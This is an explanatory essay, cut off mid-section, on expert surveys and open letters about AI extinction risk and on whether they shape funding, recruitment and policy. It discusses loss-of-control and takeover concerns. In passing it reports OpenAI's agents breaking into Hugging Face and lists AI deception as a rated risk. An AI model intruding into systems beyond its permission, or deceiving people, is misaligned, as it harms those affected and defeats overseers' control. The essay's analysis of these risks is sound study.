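# How expert surveys and warnings about AI risk affect research funding, recruitment, public opinion and policy

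## The surveys and statements of concern about AI

Many artificial intelligence (AI) researchers believe that the technology could one day cause a catastrophe, possibly even human extinction. The best-known argument for this view is that nobody yet knows how to give a machine goals that reliably match human ones, so a machine much more capable than people might escape human control if its goals were slightly wrong. Others fear that people would use such machines to do harm, for example by designing viruses or policing whole populations. Many other researchers reject the idea or think it distracts from the harm AI already does.

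Since the 2010s, experts have made their concern about AI public in three main ways. They have answered expert surveys, which are questionnaires given to a defined group of specialists and reported in aggregate. They have signed joint statements, which are short texts or open letters that show who agrees with a given wording. Some have also spoken for themselves, in interviews, on social media or when quitting an AI company. Supporters hope that these surveys and warnings steer money and talent into safety research (work on keeping advanced AI systems from causing serious harm) and push governments to act. Some critics fear that they have these effects. Before judging their influence, it helps to know what the experts said, because people often quote the survey numbers without the questions.

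### What each kind of publication can show

Only an expert survey can estimate what proportion of a group holds a view. The organisers can invite everyone who published at certain conferences, for example, and get a usable estimate for that group if enough of them answer. Two errors can distort the estimate. Non-response bias arises when the people who answer differ in their views from those who don't, and nine in ten invitees did not answer the most recent large survey. A framing effect is a change in answers caused by a question's wording rather than its substance. Even a survey free of both errors would measure only what people believe about an unprecedented event. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) acknowledged in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that their respondents are experts in AI research and may have no particular skill at forecasting.

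A joint statement does not show what share of a field agrees with it. A thousand signatures could be half of the field or a fiftieth of it, and nobody counts the people who read the text and declined to sign. Drafters also have a reason to keep the wording minimal, since more people can then sign, and two signatories who agree on a sentence may still differ tenfold in how likely they think the harm is. A joint statement does establish that certain named people were willing to put their reputations behind its wording, which has some value when those people run AI companies.

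An individual's warning can give reasons and describe what goes on inside a company, which surveys and joint statements have little room to do. But it is evidence of only one person's belief, and any claim that colleagues agree is hearsay until somebody asks them. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, raised a more basic objection in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. She said that people must be able to prove or disprove a scientific claim, or it starts to resemble a religious argument. Her objection also applies to surveys, because nobody can check a 10% chance of extinction against a record of past extinctions.

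### The polls that ask for a probability

In 2012 and 2013, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran a poll whose approach later surveys followed. They wrote to 549 people in four groups: participants at a conference on the philosophy of AI, participants at conferences on human-level AI, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most-cited authors in the field. They asked when machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, and how good or bad the long-run result would be. On average, respondents gave a probability of 18% to the worst outcome listed, an existential catastrophe. Participants at the conferences on human-level AI gave it 24%, but the most-cited authors, only 29 of whom replied, gave it 8%.

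Katja Grace, who leads the research project AI Impacts, turned the idea into a series, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which she has run in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the latest results. ESPAI goes to people who have recently published at leading AI venues. The first two rounds covered two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and later rounds have covered six venues. Grace and her colleagues also give random subsets of respondents different wordings of a question to see how much the answers change.

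| Survey | Year | People invited | Respondents | Response rate | Median extinction estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | 549 | 170 | 31% | no median; mean 18% |
| ESPAI | 2016 | 1,634 | 352 | 21% | 5% (for an "extremely bad" outcome) |
| ESPAI | 2022 | about 4,270 | 738 | 17% | 5% |
| ESPAI | 2023 | about 18,500 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% |
| ESPAI | 2024 | 19,874 | 1,580 (of 2,052 replies) | 10% | 10% |

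The estimates in the last column do not all come from the same question. In 2016, respondents gave a probability that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)", which could be read to include lesser disasters. Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, wrote that this wording seemed ambiguous in retrospect, so she added two questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". From here on, "extinction estimate" means a respondent's probability for this outcome. It includes the possibility that people survive but permanently lose power, which press reports tend to omit.

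The new questions produced inconsistent medians. The median was 5% when Grace asked about extinction or disempowerment from AI in general, but 10% when she asked about the same outcome arising specifically because humans fail to control AI, even though this narrower event cannot be more likely. Different people had received the two questions, and Grace suspected that the true median lay close to the boundary between two popular round answers. Opinions varied widely. On the older "extremely bad" question, 48% of the 2022 respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 25% gave zero.

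In 2023 the median answer was at least 5% on all four questions of this type, according to AI Impacts, and the share of respondents who gave at least 10% ranged from 38% to 51% depending on the wording. Grace and colleagues found that 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Critics soon disputed the value of such figures, as in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

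AI Impacts collected the answers for the 2024 round in December of that year but did not publish them until September 2026, so they predate the AI systems and security incidents that were in the news at publication. The Hungarian news site Portfolio (2026) reported the results in detail. On the general question, the median was 10% and the mean was 18.3%, which is higher because a minority of respondents gave very large numbers. AI Impacts pooled 1,489 answers to three versions of the question and found that 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more and 26% put it at 25% or more.

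The median doubled in a year, but opinion probably shifted less than that suggests. On one of the wordings, up to 51% of respondents had already given at least 10% in 2023, and when so many people choose either 5% or 10%, a modest change in answers can move the median from one to the other.

Other answers changed more steadily. In the 2016 round, ESPAI respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2061. That date moved to 2059 in the 2022 round, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. The share who wanted society to give safety research a higher priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 69% in 2022 and was 72% in 2024. Respondents were more divided on the speed of AI development. In the 2024 round, 34% said they would be most optimistic if progress sped up, 34% if it slowed down, and 29% preferred the current pace.

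### Three studies that ask something else

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) argues that it is a mistake to ask AI researchers for probabilities, because doing so treats them as if they had privileged access to the future and hides how uncertain and divided they are. In June and July 2024, the group, based at University College London, emailed a survey to 99,516 researchers who had recently published AI papers. They report a response rate of 7.6%, which matches the number of people who began the questionnaire; 5.3% of those invited finished it. The group analysed 4,260 responses.

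The survey included multiple-choice questions and an open one, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 3,718 people who answered the open question, 3% named existential risk. Even the most common worry, malicious use, accounted for only 10.6% of answers, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Another 4% wrote about alignment and control, meaning whether AI systems will do what people want and stay under human direction, which many safety researchers would count as part of the concern about existential risk. In the sample, 87% thought that AI's benefits outweighed its risks or that the two were in balance.

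The UCL survey's 3% and ESPAI's 51% can both be right, because a person can think extinction 10% likely and still name deepfakes when allowed only one worry, as Portfolio also points out. The order of concerns is much the same in the 2024 ESPAI answers. When AI Impacts listed scenarios for the next thirty years, 83% of respondents said that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, while fewer than half said so of powerful AI with badly set goals. The UCL result is good evidence of what researchers worry about most, but little evidence of how likely they think the worst case is.

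The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of AI scientists, people from industry, economists and policy researchers every month. It compares their answers with those of the public and of "superforecasters", people who have done unusually well at forecasting. The April and May 2026 wave covered the timing and size of AI's effects. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert saw an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The survey defined this strictly, as a system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. If it does arrive, the median expert expected it by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047.

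The panel also rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale. Experts gave 35% to the level of electricity, 24% to that of agriculture and 11% to the top level, an impact comparable to the rise of humans. In the same wave, 57.5% of the experts expected AI's effect on the United States over the next twenty years to be positive, and none of the ratings is a forecast of disaster.

In the same institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, forecasters put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%, according to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). Saeri and colleagues used a different method, a Delphi study, in which experts give ratings anonymously, read one another's reasons and rate again. In late 2025 they took 272 experts through three rounds on 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts estimated how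 likely each risk was to do catastrophic harm within five years, first if governments and companies carried on as usual and then if they took some practical precautions.

With business as usual, the panel's average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest in the published ranking was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or skill at designing weapons. With precautions, the average was above 10% for five risks and between 5% and 10% for the rest. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. This threshold is far short of extinction, and a bad enough financial crash or cyberattack would meet it without killing anyone. The experts gave a separate estimate for each risk, but NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports the result as a single 10% chance of catastrophe.

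### Joint statements from 2015 to 2026

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, published the first of the well-known open letters in January 2015. The demand was mild. Signatories including Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, asked for more research on making AI systems robust and beneficial, and the institute attached a list of research priorities. (Grants followed later that year.)

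In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model, the same institute made a far more drastic request. The signatories, including Musk, Russell and the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly.

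Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement. It called for the world to make reducing the danger of human extinction from AI "a global priority", as it should with pandemics, nuclear war and other threats to whole societies. The full sentence is in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). The statement contains no policy proposal or probability estimate, so people who would never have agreed to a pause could sign it. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton signed. NDTV also lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Daniela Amodei of Anthropic and Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind as signatories. Altman had not signed the March letter.

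In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute issued another statement, this time calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The prohibition would last until there was broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be safe and controllable, and strong public support for going ahead. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed, as did Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist. Such a list shows that the coalition is broad, but because it includes non-experts, it is weaker evidence of what experts think.

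People inside the AI industry signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter from July 2026. Information Age's *‘Superhuman’ AI agents are actively stealing your data* counts more than 1,250 researchers among the signatories, including staff and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, such as Meta's chief AI scientist, Shengjia Zhao. Information Age describes the letter as a plea to the US government to slow AI down, and the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* says it urges Washington to coordinate a global slowdown. The passages that Information Age quotes are more cautious. They say that society may need "the option to buy time to address emerging risks" and that the world lacks "the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". Someone could agree with those passages and believe that the tools should exist but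 that it is not yet time to use them.

### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and explained his decision on X. He had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI working on pretraining, the first and largest stage in building a language model. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces a post in which he wrote that the people who build AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He denied that this was a marketing stunt. He said that executives and senior researchers pick sensible-sounding phrases for the press but express fear in private.

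Coxon accused both OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives". He said many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", according to International Business Times. He said people at Anthropic understand the stakes but race anyway because "they believe no one else will act responsibly", according to Mother Jones.

His central claim is about what other people believe, so an expert survey could in principle test it, but ESPAI is poorly suited to this. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts itself thinks its sample probably under-represents researchers at the leading companies, because those companies publish less and less at the venues it draws names from.

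Some colleagues answered in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests models for safety, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance of this within the next decade above 10%. The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times article gives the period as "this decade", which would be less than half as long. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* includes Hubinger's qualification that the risk from present models is low. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, backed Coxon's account. He said that plenty of researchers think their own work could lead to the death of every human being, and that his job had been to find ways of preventing it. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI was less specific, saying that humanity would be "quite lucky" to find a path between all the bad outcomes at the current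 pace.

Better-known figures also voiced concern. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quoted Paul Christiano, a prominent AI alignment researcher, who now saw "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", but said in the same interview that nobody knows how to estimate it. Mother Jones noted that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has spoken of a 25% chance that AI development goes "very, very badly". These warnings appear close together in news coverage, but they describe different outcomes. Losing control of AI would not necessarily lead to extinction, and AI development could go very badly without killing everyone.

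Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, released filmed interviews with current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It had recorded 22 interviews and published 12 when SMARTmania covered the series in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about half, comparing it to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at at least 10%, which he finds absurdly high, and said he would leave if he did not think his work was reducing the risk. His colleague Mary Phuong told viewers to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her salary.

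Palisade does not claim that the twelve interviewees speak for their companies. It approached people through its own contacts, and those who had something to say were the most likely to agree to an interview. Members of safety teams are also over-represented. The interviews show that others share Coxon's view, but not how many of the people who build these systems do.

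## Three views of what expert concern does

People who agree about the content of expert surveys and statements can still disagree about the effects of publishing them. Those who hold the *legitimacy view* think publication has made a neglected problem respectable, and that money, talent and political attention rightly followed. Those who hold the *by-product view* doubt that it changed much, since the events that worry experts also worry everyone else. Those who hold the *distortion view* think publication has had a real influence and regret it.

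### The legitimacy view

Katja Grace gives a simple version of this view in AI Impacts' *FAQ* about ESPAI. She writes that people have often assumed that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk. If that were true, the public would have a strong reason to feel reassured. The survey answers disprove this assumption, and so make a case for investigating the risk seriously. The argument holds even if researchers are poor forecasters and their 5% is badly wrong, because it would still be false that the people closest to the technology are confident of its safety.

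Grace adds that governments cannot decide whether to rush a technology or regulate it carefully without guessing at its benefits and harms. She would often prefer the guesses of many fairly well-informed people to the unstated guess of whoever is deciding. She does not want anyone to act on the exact figures, which she calls rough estimates.

Spelled out, the legitimacy view has five premises:

1. Many people, including some AI researchers, believe that almost nobody in the field takes the risk of catastrophe seriously.
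2. That belief is false.
3. It keeps money, careers and political attention away from the problem, and makes worried researchers reluctant to speak.
4. Surveys and joint statements correct it more effectively than private conversations can.
5. The problem deserves the resources that it then receives.

The first premise was once easy to find in print. In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, published "No, Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity" in MIT Technology Review. He had asked fellows of the field's main American association when superintelligence would arrive. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that 80 people answered, a response rate of 41%. None expected superintelligence within 10 years, 7.5% said 10 to 25 years, 67.5% more than 25 years, and 25% never. Etzioni called anything over 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and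 concluded that few experts saw a threat.

In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Russell replied that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" and found his answer cited as evidence that he was unworried. By Etzioni's reasoning, they wrote, people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. They preferred Müller and Bostrom's poll, which did ask about bad outcomes and which Bostrom had cited in his book *Superintelligence*. By their account, more than half of the most-cited researchers who replied (perhaps as few as 15 of 29) put the chance of a bad or extremely bad result at 15% or more.

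Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous colleague who had likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, but he stood by his main point that scientists should assess claims about AI risk with data. Both sides assumed that expert opinion mattered and disagreed about who had asked the right question.

Before there were large surveys, people relied on lists of experts. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* named distinguished researchers who were worried, in response to a list from the writer Ramez Naam. The blog's *Book Review* (2020) later made the respectability argument explicitly, calling Russell's *Human Compatible* important partly "as an artifact" because it proved that top scientists now thought AI safety was worth a book.

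### Why worried people might stay quiet

Social psychologists have identified one possible reason why a researcher who fears a catastrophe would say nothing, which they call pluralistic ignorance. Many members of a group privately hold a view, but each believes that few others do, because each sees only what the others say and do in public. For example, a confused student who sees no raised hands concludes that everyone else understood the lecture, so he keeps his own hand down, which misleads the rest. A note in the economist Timur Kuran's *Now out of Never* (1991) traces the idea to Floyd Allport in 1924 and the term to Richard Schanck in 1932.

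The organisers of the two 2023 statements both described AI research as a field in which people kept their concerns private. Albergotti (2023), in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, interviewed Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, who said there had been "a huge amount of pent up anxiety" that people were afraid to express in case others branded them "Luddite scaremongers". He said he had never expected an immediate pause and mainly wanted to make people feel safe discussing one. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, quotes Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, on the "very common misconception, even in the A.I. community" that there were only a handful of doomers. Hendrycks said many people would express concern privately. These are the impressions of two campaigners, who presumably hear from worried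 researchers more often than most people do, and neither offered a measurement.

According to its preamble, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* is meant to make severe risks easier to raise and to create "common knowledge" of how many experts take them seriously. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A researcher who reads ESPAI learns that many colleagues are worried, but not whether her boss is among them or has seen the survey. If her boss signs a public statement, she knows that her boss is worried and has seen the statement. Connor Leahy, who ran the AI company Conjecture, claimed immediate success, saying in ABC's *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI* that the statement showed it was "common knowledge" that the threats were real.

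Kuran also supplied a mechanism by which such a silence might end suddenly. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, asked why the French, Russian and Iranian revolutions surprised almost everyone, including their leaders, yet seemed inevitable afterwards. His answer begins with preference falsification, which means expressing in public a preference that one does not hold in private. In his model, each person publicly supports either the government or the opposition, whichever gives the higher value of

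V = R + N

where R is the reputational reward for taking that side and N is the satisfaction of being true to oneself. R grows with the share of people already on the side in question. N shrinks as a person's public position moves away from their private one. Nobody switches sides in order to change the country, because one person's support makes almost no difference to the outcome.

Each person therefore has a threshold, the level of expected opposition at which it becomes worth switching. People who privately want change most have the lowest thresholds. A collapse then runs as follows:

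1. People expect no open opposition, so even those who hate the government support it in public.
2. Something makes the opposition look bigger. Kuran suggests, as one possibility, that somebody exposes how many people are hiding their views.
3. Those with the lowest thresholds switch.
4. Their example makes the opposition bigger still, which brings in people with somewhat higher thresholds, and so on.

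Kuran called this a bandwagon, and many people now call it a preference cascade. In one of his examples, the tipping point is 20%. If people expect the opposition's share to be smaller than that, its support falls to zero, and if they expect it to be larger, support grows until everyone has joined. Kuran wrote that a shock to expectations has this effect only if conditions are already right. In another example, where fewer people privately want change and the opposition has less to offer those who join, no rise in expectations is large enough to start a revolution.

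In the case of AI, an anonymous survey could be the exposure in step 2, and the signatures on a statement could be steps 3 and 4. The history of the 2023 extinction statement roughly fits this sequence. According to Roose, its organisers first shared it with a few prominent experts, including Hinton, and it then reached several major laboratories, where some employees signed. This order is only weak evidence of a cascade, because a sensible organiser would approach well-known experts first anyway.

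### The by-product view

On the by-product view, money, careers and laws would have gone much the same way if nobody had published a survey or an open letter. It is more a null hypothesis, the assumption of no effect that a researcher tries to disprove, than a party. Nobody campaigns for it, and some of the best evidence for it comes from people who want expert warnings to have influence. Its premises are:

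1. New AI systems, incidents and arguments change the minds of donors, students, voters and politicians directly.
2. The same things make experts more worried, or more willing to admit it.
3. Expert concern and public action would therefore rise together even if neither caused the other.
4. A few important donors found the arguments convincing before any large survey existed.
5. Until someone shows otherwise, the sensible assumption is that publishing expert opinion added little.

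Dafoe and Russell's article defending Bostrom's survey data also supports the first premise. They argue that *Superintelligence* had its impact because it explained clearly why such an AI might do great harm and why people should start work on the problem early, not because of the surveys. Tegmark began his explanation of the pause letter with GPT-4, which had arrived sooner than most experts expected.

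Timing also supports the by-product view. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), issued with its extinction statement, cited a recent poll in which 61% of Americans already believed that AI threatened humanity's future. The statement cannot have caused that result, though the pause letter, published two months before the statement, might have contributed to it.

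The first ESPAI survey is a more telling case. A writer for Vox recalled that its 5% median had looked like a fluke in 2016, when hardly anyone was discussing catastrophe from AI. By the time of the 2023 survey, AI could write passable college essays, companies were spending billions on more powerful systems, and the result seemed believable, though the median was still 5%. According to AI Impacts, the first survey was the 16th most discussed paper in the world in 2017, which suggests that the number alone did not persuade people even when it received wide attention.

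A supporter of the legitimacy view can reply that the number could not have an effect until people were ready to listen. This is close to what Kuran's model implies. A change in private opinion can make a cascade possible but cannot start one by itself, and revealing hidden views can start one only if the conditions for it already exist. New AI systems might change private opinion and published concern might reveal hidden views, in which case both would be necessary.

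Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, describes the warnings of autumn 2026 as part of a "preference cascade". He says it sped up after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, and reached a tipping point when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He then cites Robert O'Callahan, who left Google, where his team was working on faster and cheaper AI chips, because he thought progress was already too fast. Mowshowitz's account is plausible, but it rests on the order of events. Kuran himself cautioned that a revolution exposes so many hidden conflicts that a writer can afterwards explain it with almost any theory.

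The disagreement is about what donors, recruits and politicians would have done without the survey or statement. The answer could differ from case to case. Mowshowitz reports that Greg Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, became convinced of the danger by reading *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* before the Hugging Face incident. A survey may have had no further effect on him but a considerable effect on a colleague who had not read the book.

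### The distortion view

Many critics of the warnings credit them with at least as much influence as supporters do. In the 2024 round of ESPAI, AI Impacts offered people who declined the survey a link to explain why. Twelve used it, and two of them said they wanted to prevent the consequences they expected from such research. Their concerns included advocacy for slowing AI down and attention to long-term risks at the expense of what one of them called systemic problems. Twelve responses from the thousands who declined cannot show how common this opinion is, but some of the researchers the survey is meant to represent do hold it.

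The distortion view combines these premises:

1. Extinction estimates and expert warnings influence the press, donors and lawmakers.
2. The evidence behind them is too weak to justify that influence.
3. They come disproportionately from a small network of people and funders, or from companies that stand to gain.
4. Money and attention are limited, so speculative dangers crowd out harms that people already suffer.

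Few critics argue for all four. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who studies effective altruism, objects mainly to who is setting the agenda. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, and it has increasingly focused on AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Several funders associated with it have supported AI Impacts. Weiss-Blatt told Scientific American that more and more people were reconsidering whether effective altruism should set the agenda for the AI industry and its regulation.

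Grace responded that her colleagues' opinions vary more than people think, and that she has written a detailed case against expecting AI to cause extinction. In the FAQ she says that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so she has little incentive to please funders. That is a fair response to a charge of bias, but it does little to answer Weiss-Blatt's complaint. If money is easier to get for surveys about extinction than for surveys about other harms, funders are influencing the agenda even if every answer is honest.

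Heidy Khlaaf's objection that nobody can prove or disprove the claims concerns evidence, and it applies regardless of who paid for the research. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, told Scripps News that "handwaving" about an unfathomable superintelligence is fine in casual conversation, but that legislation needs a chain of physical evidence and measurable consequences. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor consider the probability estimates themselves too unreliable to inform policy.

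Someone can accept all of this and still support studying the danger. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in ESPAI because he thought many of its questions took the doomers' perspective. He wants funders to pay for research that carefully assesses each risk and benefit. Grace also wants more dedicated analysis, so they disagree more about the survey than about what should happen next.

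These critics can point to how people repeat the figures. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns against building superintelligence, appeared on TVW, Washington State's public-affairs broadcaster. He told viewers that the median AI researcher saw "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". Like many press reports, he left out permanent disempowerment, which the figure also covers.

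Other critics worry about distraction. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in ESPAI and later regretted it. He told Scientific American that people use vague talk of extinction as a "smokescreen" to divert attention from more urgent problems. Grace replied that different concerns "all add together as an emphasis to be careful". If she is right, a warning about extinction could help someone who campaigns against biased algorithms.

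Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute shares the worry about distraction but also questions the motive behind the extinction statement, calling it "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" in Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff compared its signatories to people who shout "hold me back!" before a fight they do not intend to start, although he also told the magazine that most of them mean well. Mowshowitz disputes this charge, arguing that companies that wanted to spread fear as marketing would not discourage their own staff from talking about it.

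Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, considers the risk of an unstoppable AI takeover overblown. In TVW's report, he says the biggest danger is "capture and centralized control of AI", because AI will mediate all the information people receive. Sceptics mentioned in the same report fear that talk of doomsday could produce rules that favour the largest companies over smaller competitors. This could happen even if every warning were sincere, since a frightened legislature might write safety rules that only a giant company could afford to follow.

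The complaints about motive are hard to reconcile. A movement that wants to restrain AI companies is unlikely to be running the same campaign as companies that want to sell more AI, though both might find the same frightening statement useful. A reader could therefore accept Khlaaf's and LeCun's objections while rejecting Baker's.

Kuran's work also provides a mechanism for the distortion view. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, describe how a danger can seem more plausible simply because people talk about it more. Some listeners take other people's apparent beliefs as evidence, and others go along to stay socially acceptable. Activists can start the process deliberately. Kuran and Sunstein (2012), in *Controlling Availability Cascades*, accept that these cascades may have desirable effects on risk regulation, but their examples of harm include mass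 anxiety about foods with no scientifically confirmed hazard.

In a preference cascade, people reveal a belief they already held, whereas in an availability cascade they acquire one or pretend to. From outside, both look like a growing list of names. Answers people gave in confidence before the subject became popular can help distinguish the two. ESPAI's 2016 median of 5% is some evidence that later publicity did not create the concern among researchers, but it doesn't show how voters or politicians came to share it.

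### Where the views part

Part of the quarrel is about how dangerous AI is. Two people could agree that a statement moved a billion dollars into safety research and disagree about whether to celebrate. Most of the other disagreements are about matters that evidence could help to settle:

- **Are the figures sound enough to guide decisions?** Grace's basic argument needs only widespread concern. Anyone who puts 5% or 10% into a calculation of what to spend or prohibit needs the number itself to be roughly right.
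- **How much does published concern change public opinion, research funding, recruitment and policy?** These are separate effects, and the by-product view could be right about donors and wrong about voters.
- **Do warnings about extinction take attention and money from present harms?** Van Erven thinks they do, while Grace expects the concerns to reinforce one another.
- **Do the warnings help the companies that build AI?** They might attract customers and investors, speed up development, or lead to rules that keep smaller competitors out. Each of these could happen without the others, and none requires the people who give the warnings to be insincere.

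## Whether the survey figures are sound enough to guide decisions

The ESPAI answers are evidence that concern is common only if they come from a fairly typical sample and reflect what respondents believe. They are useful as forecasts only if they are also roughly correct. An objection can therefore undermine the forecasts without weakening the evidence of concern.

### Who replies

Non-response bias could be large, since 85% of the researchers invited to the 2023 round did not take part.

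Suppose that 40% of respondents give an extinction estimate of at least 10%, and that researchers who think this way are three times as likely to reply as everyone else. Take 100 respondents, 40 of them worried in this sense and 60 not. At a response rate of 15%, they come from about 667 invitees. The worried ones must have replied at a rate of 33% and the others at 11%, so the 667 included about 121 worried researchers and 545 others. The true share is 18%, less than half of what the survey suggests. In general,

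true share = s / (s + k(1 − s))

where s is the share among respondents and k is how many times as likely the worried are to reply.

A bias this large would rule out the claim that around half of AI researchers put the risk at 10% or more, and the median for the whole field might well fall below 5%. But nearly one researcher in five would still put the risk at 10% or more. There is also a limit to how far non-response can bias the result. If 15% of invitees reply and 40% of those put the risk at 10% or more, they make up 6% of everyone invited, even if everyone who didn't reply would give a lower figure. For the 2024 round, which had a lower response rate, the same calculation gives a minimum of about 4%.

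Grace and colleagues took several steps that should make a threefold difference less likely. Their 2023 invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk. They offered $50 for a survey that took about 16 minutes, after a pilot in which payment substantially raised the response rate, and sent at least four reminders. Payment gives indifferent researchers a reason to take part, so it should reduce the enthusiasts' share of respondents. However, the emails included the organisers' names and links to earlier rounds, so a curious recipient could have worked out that the survey would ask about risk. In 2022 Grace tried different logos and affiliations and saw no systematic effect on who replied, though she says this was not a careful experiment.

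Some people could also have left after seeing the questions. In 2023, 492 people opened the survey and answered nothing. They could see three pages of questions, the last of which mentions extinction. In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace argues that the possible bias is small. Under the extreme assumption that all 492 would have answered zero to the "extremely bad" question, the share giving at least 5% would fall from 58% to 49%, just enough to push the median below 5%. That would change the headline result but hardly change how common concern is. Few people quit after starting the 2023 survey, which 95% of respondents finished. Only 73% finished in 2022, so that year's figures are less trustworthy on this point.

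Grace and colleagues also looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 people who had not replied. Researchers in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women 66% as common. Neither gap could change the result much, because the median was 5% in both industry and academia, and women, who generally expected less extreme outcomes, made up only about a tenth of the people compared. But public records don't show how worried people are about AI, so the comparison would have missed the bias if only the worried half of every department had replied.

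Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, ignored her invitation to take the survey. She suggested to Scientific American that junior people were more likely to reply because they had less email to answer. Researchers with more than 1,000 citations were indeed only 69% as likely to take part as the average invitee. But 59% of those who did take part gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, almost the same share as among all respondents. The share was lower, at 48%, among respondents who had spent at least 20 years in their field.

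Mitchell also complained that the six venues do not include the main conferences on AI and ethics. Safeguards against non-response cannot fix that, because people who publish only at those conferences are never invited. ESPAI's results represent authors at six technical venues, so "AI experts" is too broad a label for its respondents.

Grace asked respondents how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Those who answered "a lot" or "a great deal" gave a median extinction estimate of 9% in 2023. Those who answered "very little" or "a little", meaning that the subject had come up in conversation a few times at most, gave 5%, the same as the whole sample. This is the most persuasive check on the survey, because it shows that the 5% cannot be explained by safety researchers rushing to respond.

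This check doesn't rule out every kind of bias. Among people who have never thought about superhuman machines, pessimists might still be more likely to reply than optimists. The check also makes the 5% look less like an expert forecast, because people who can't remember thinking about superhuman machines are not authorities on whether those machines will kill everyone.

### How the wording changes the answers

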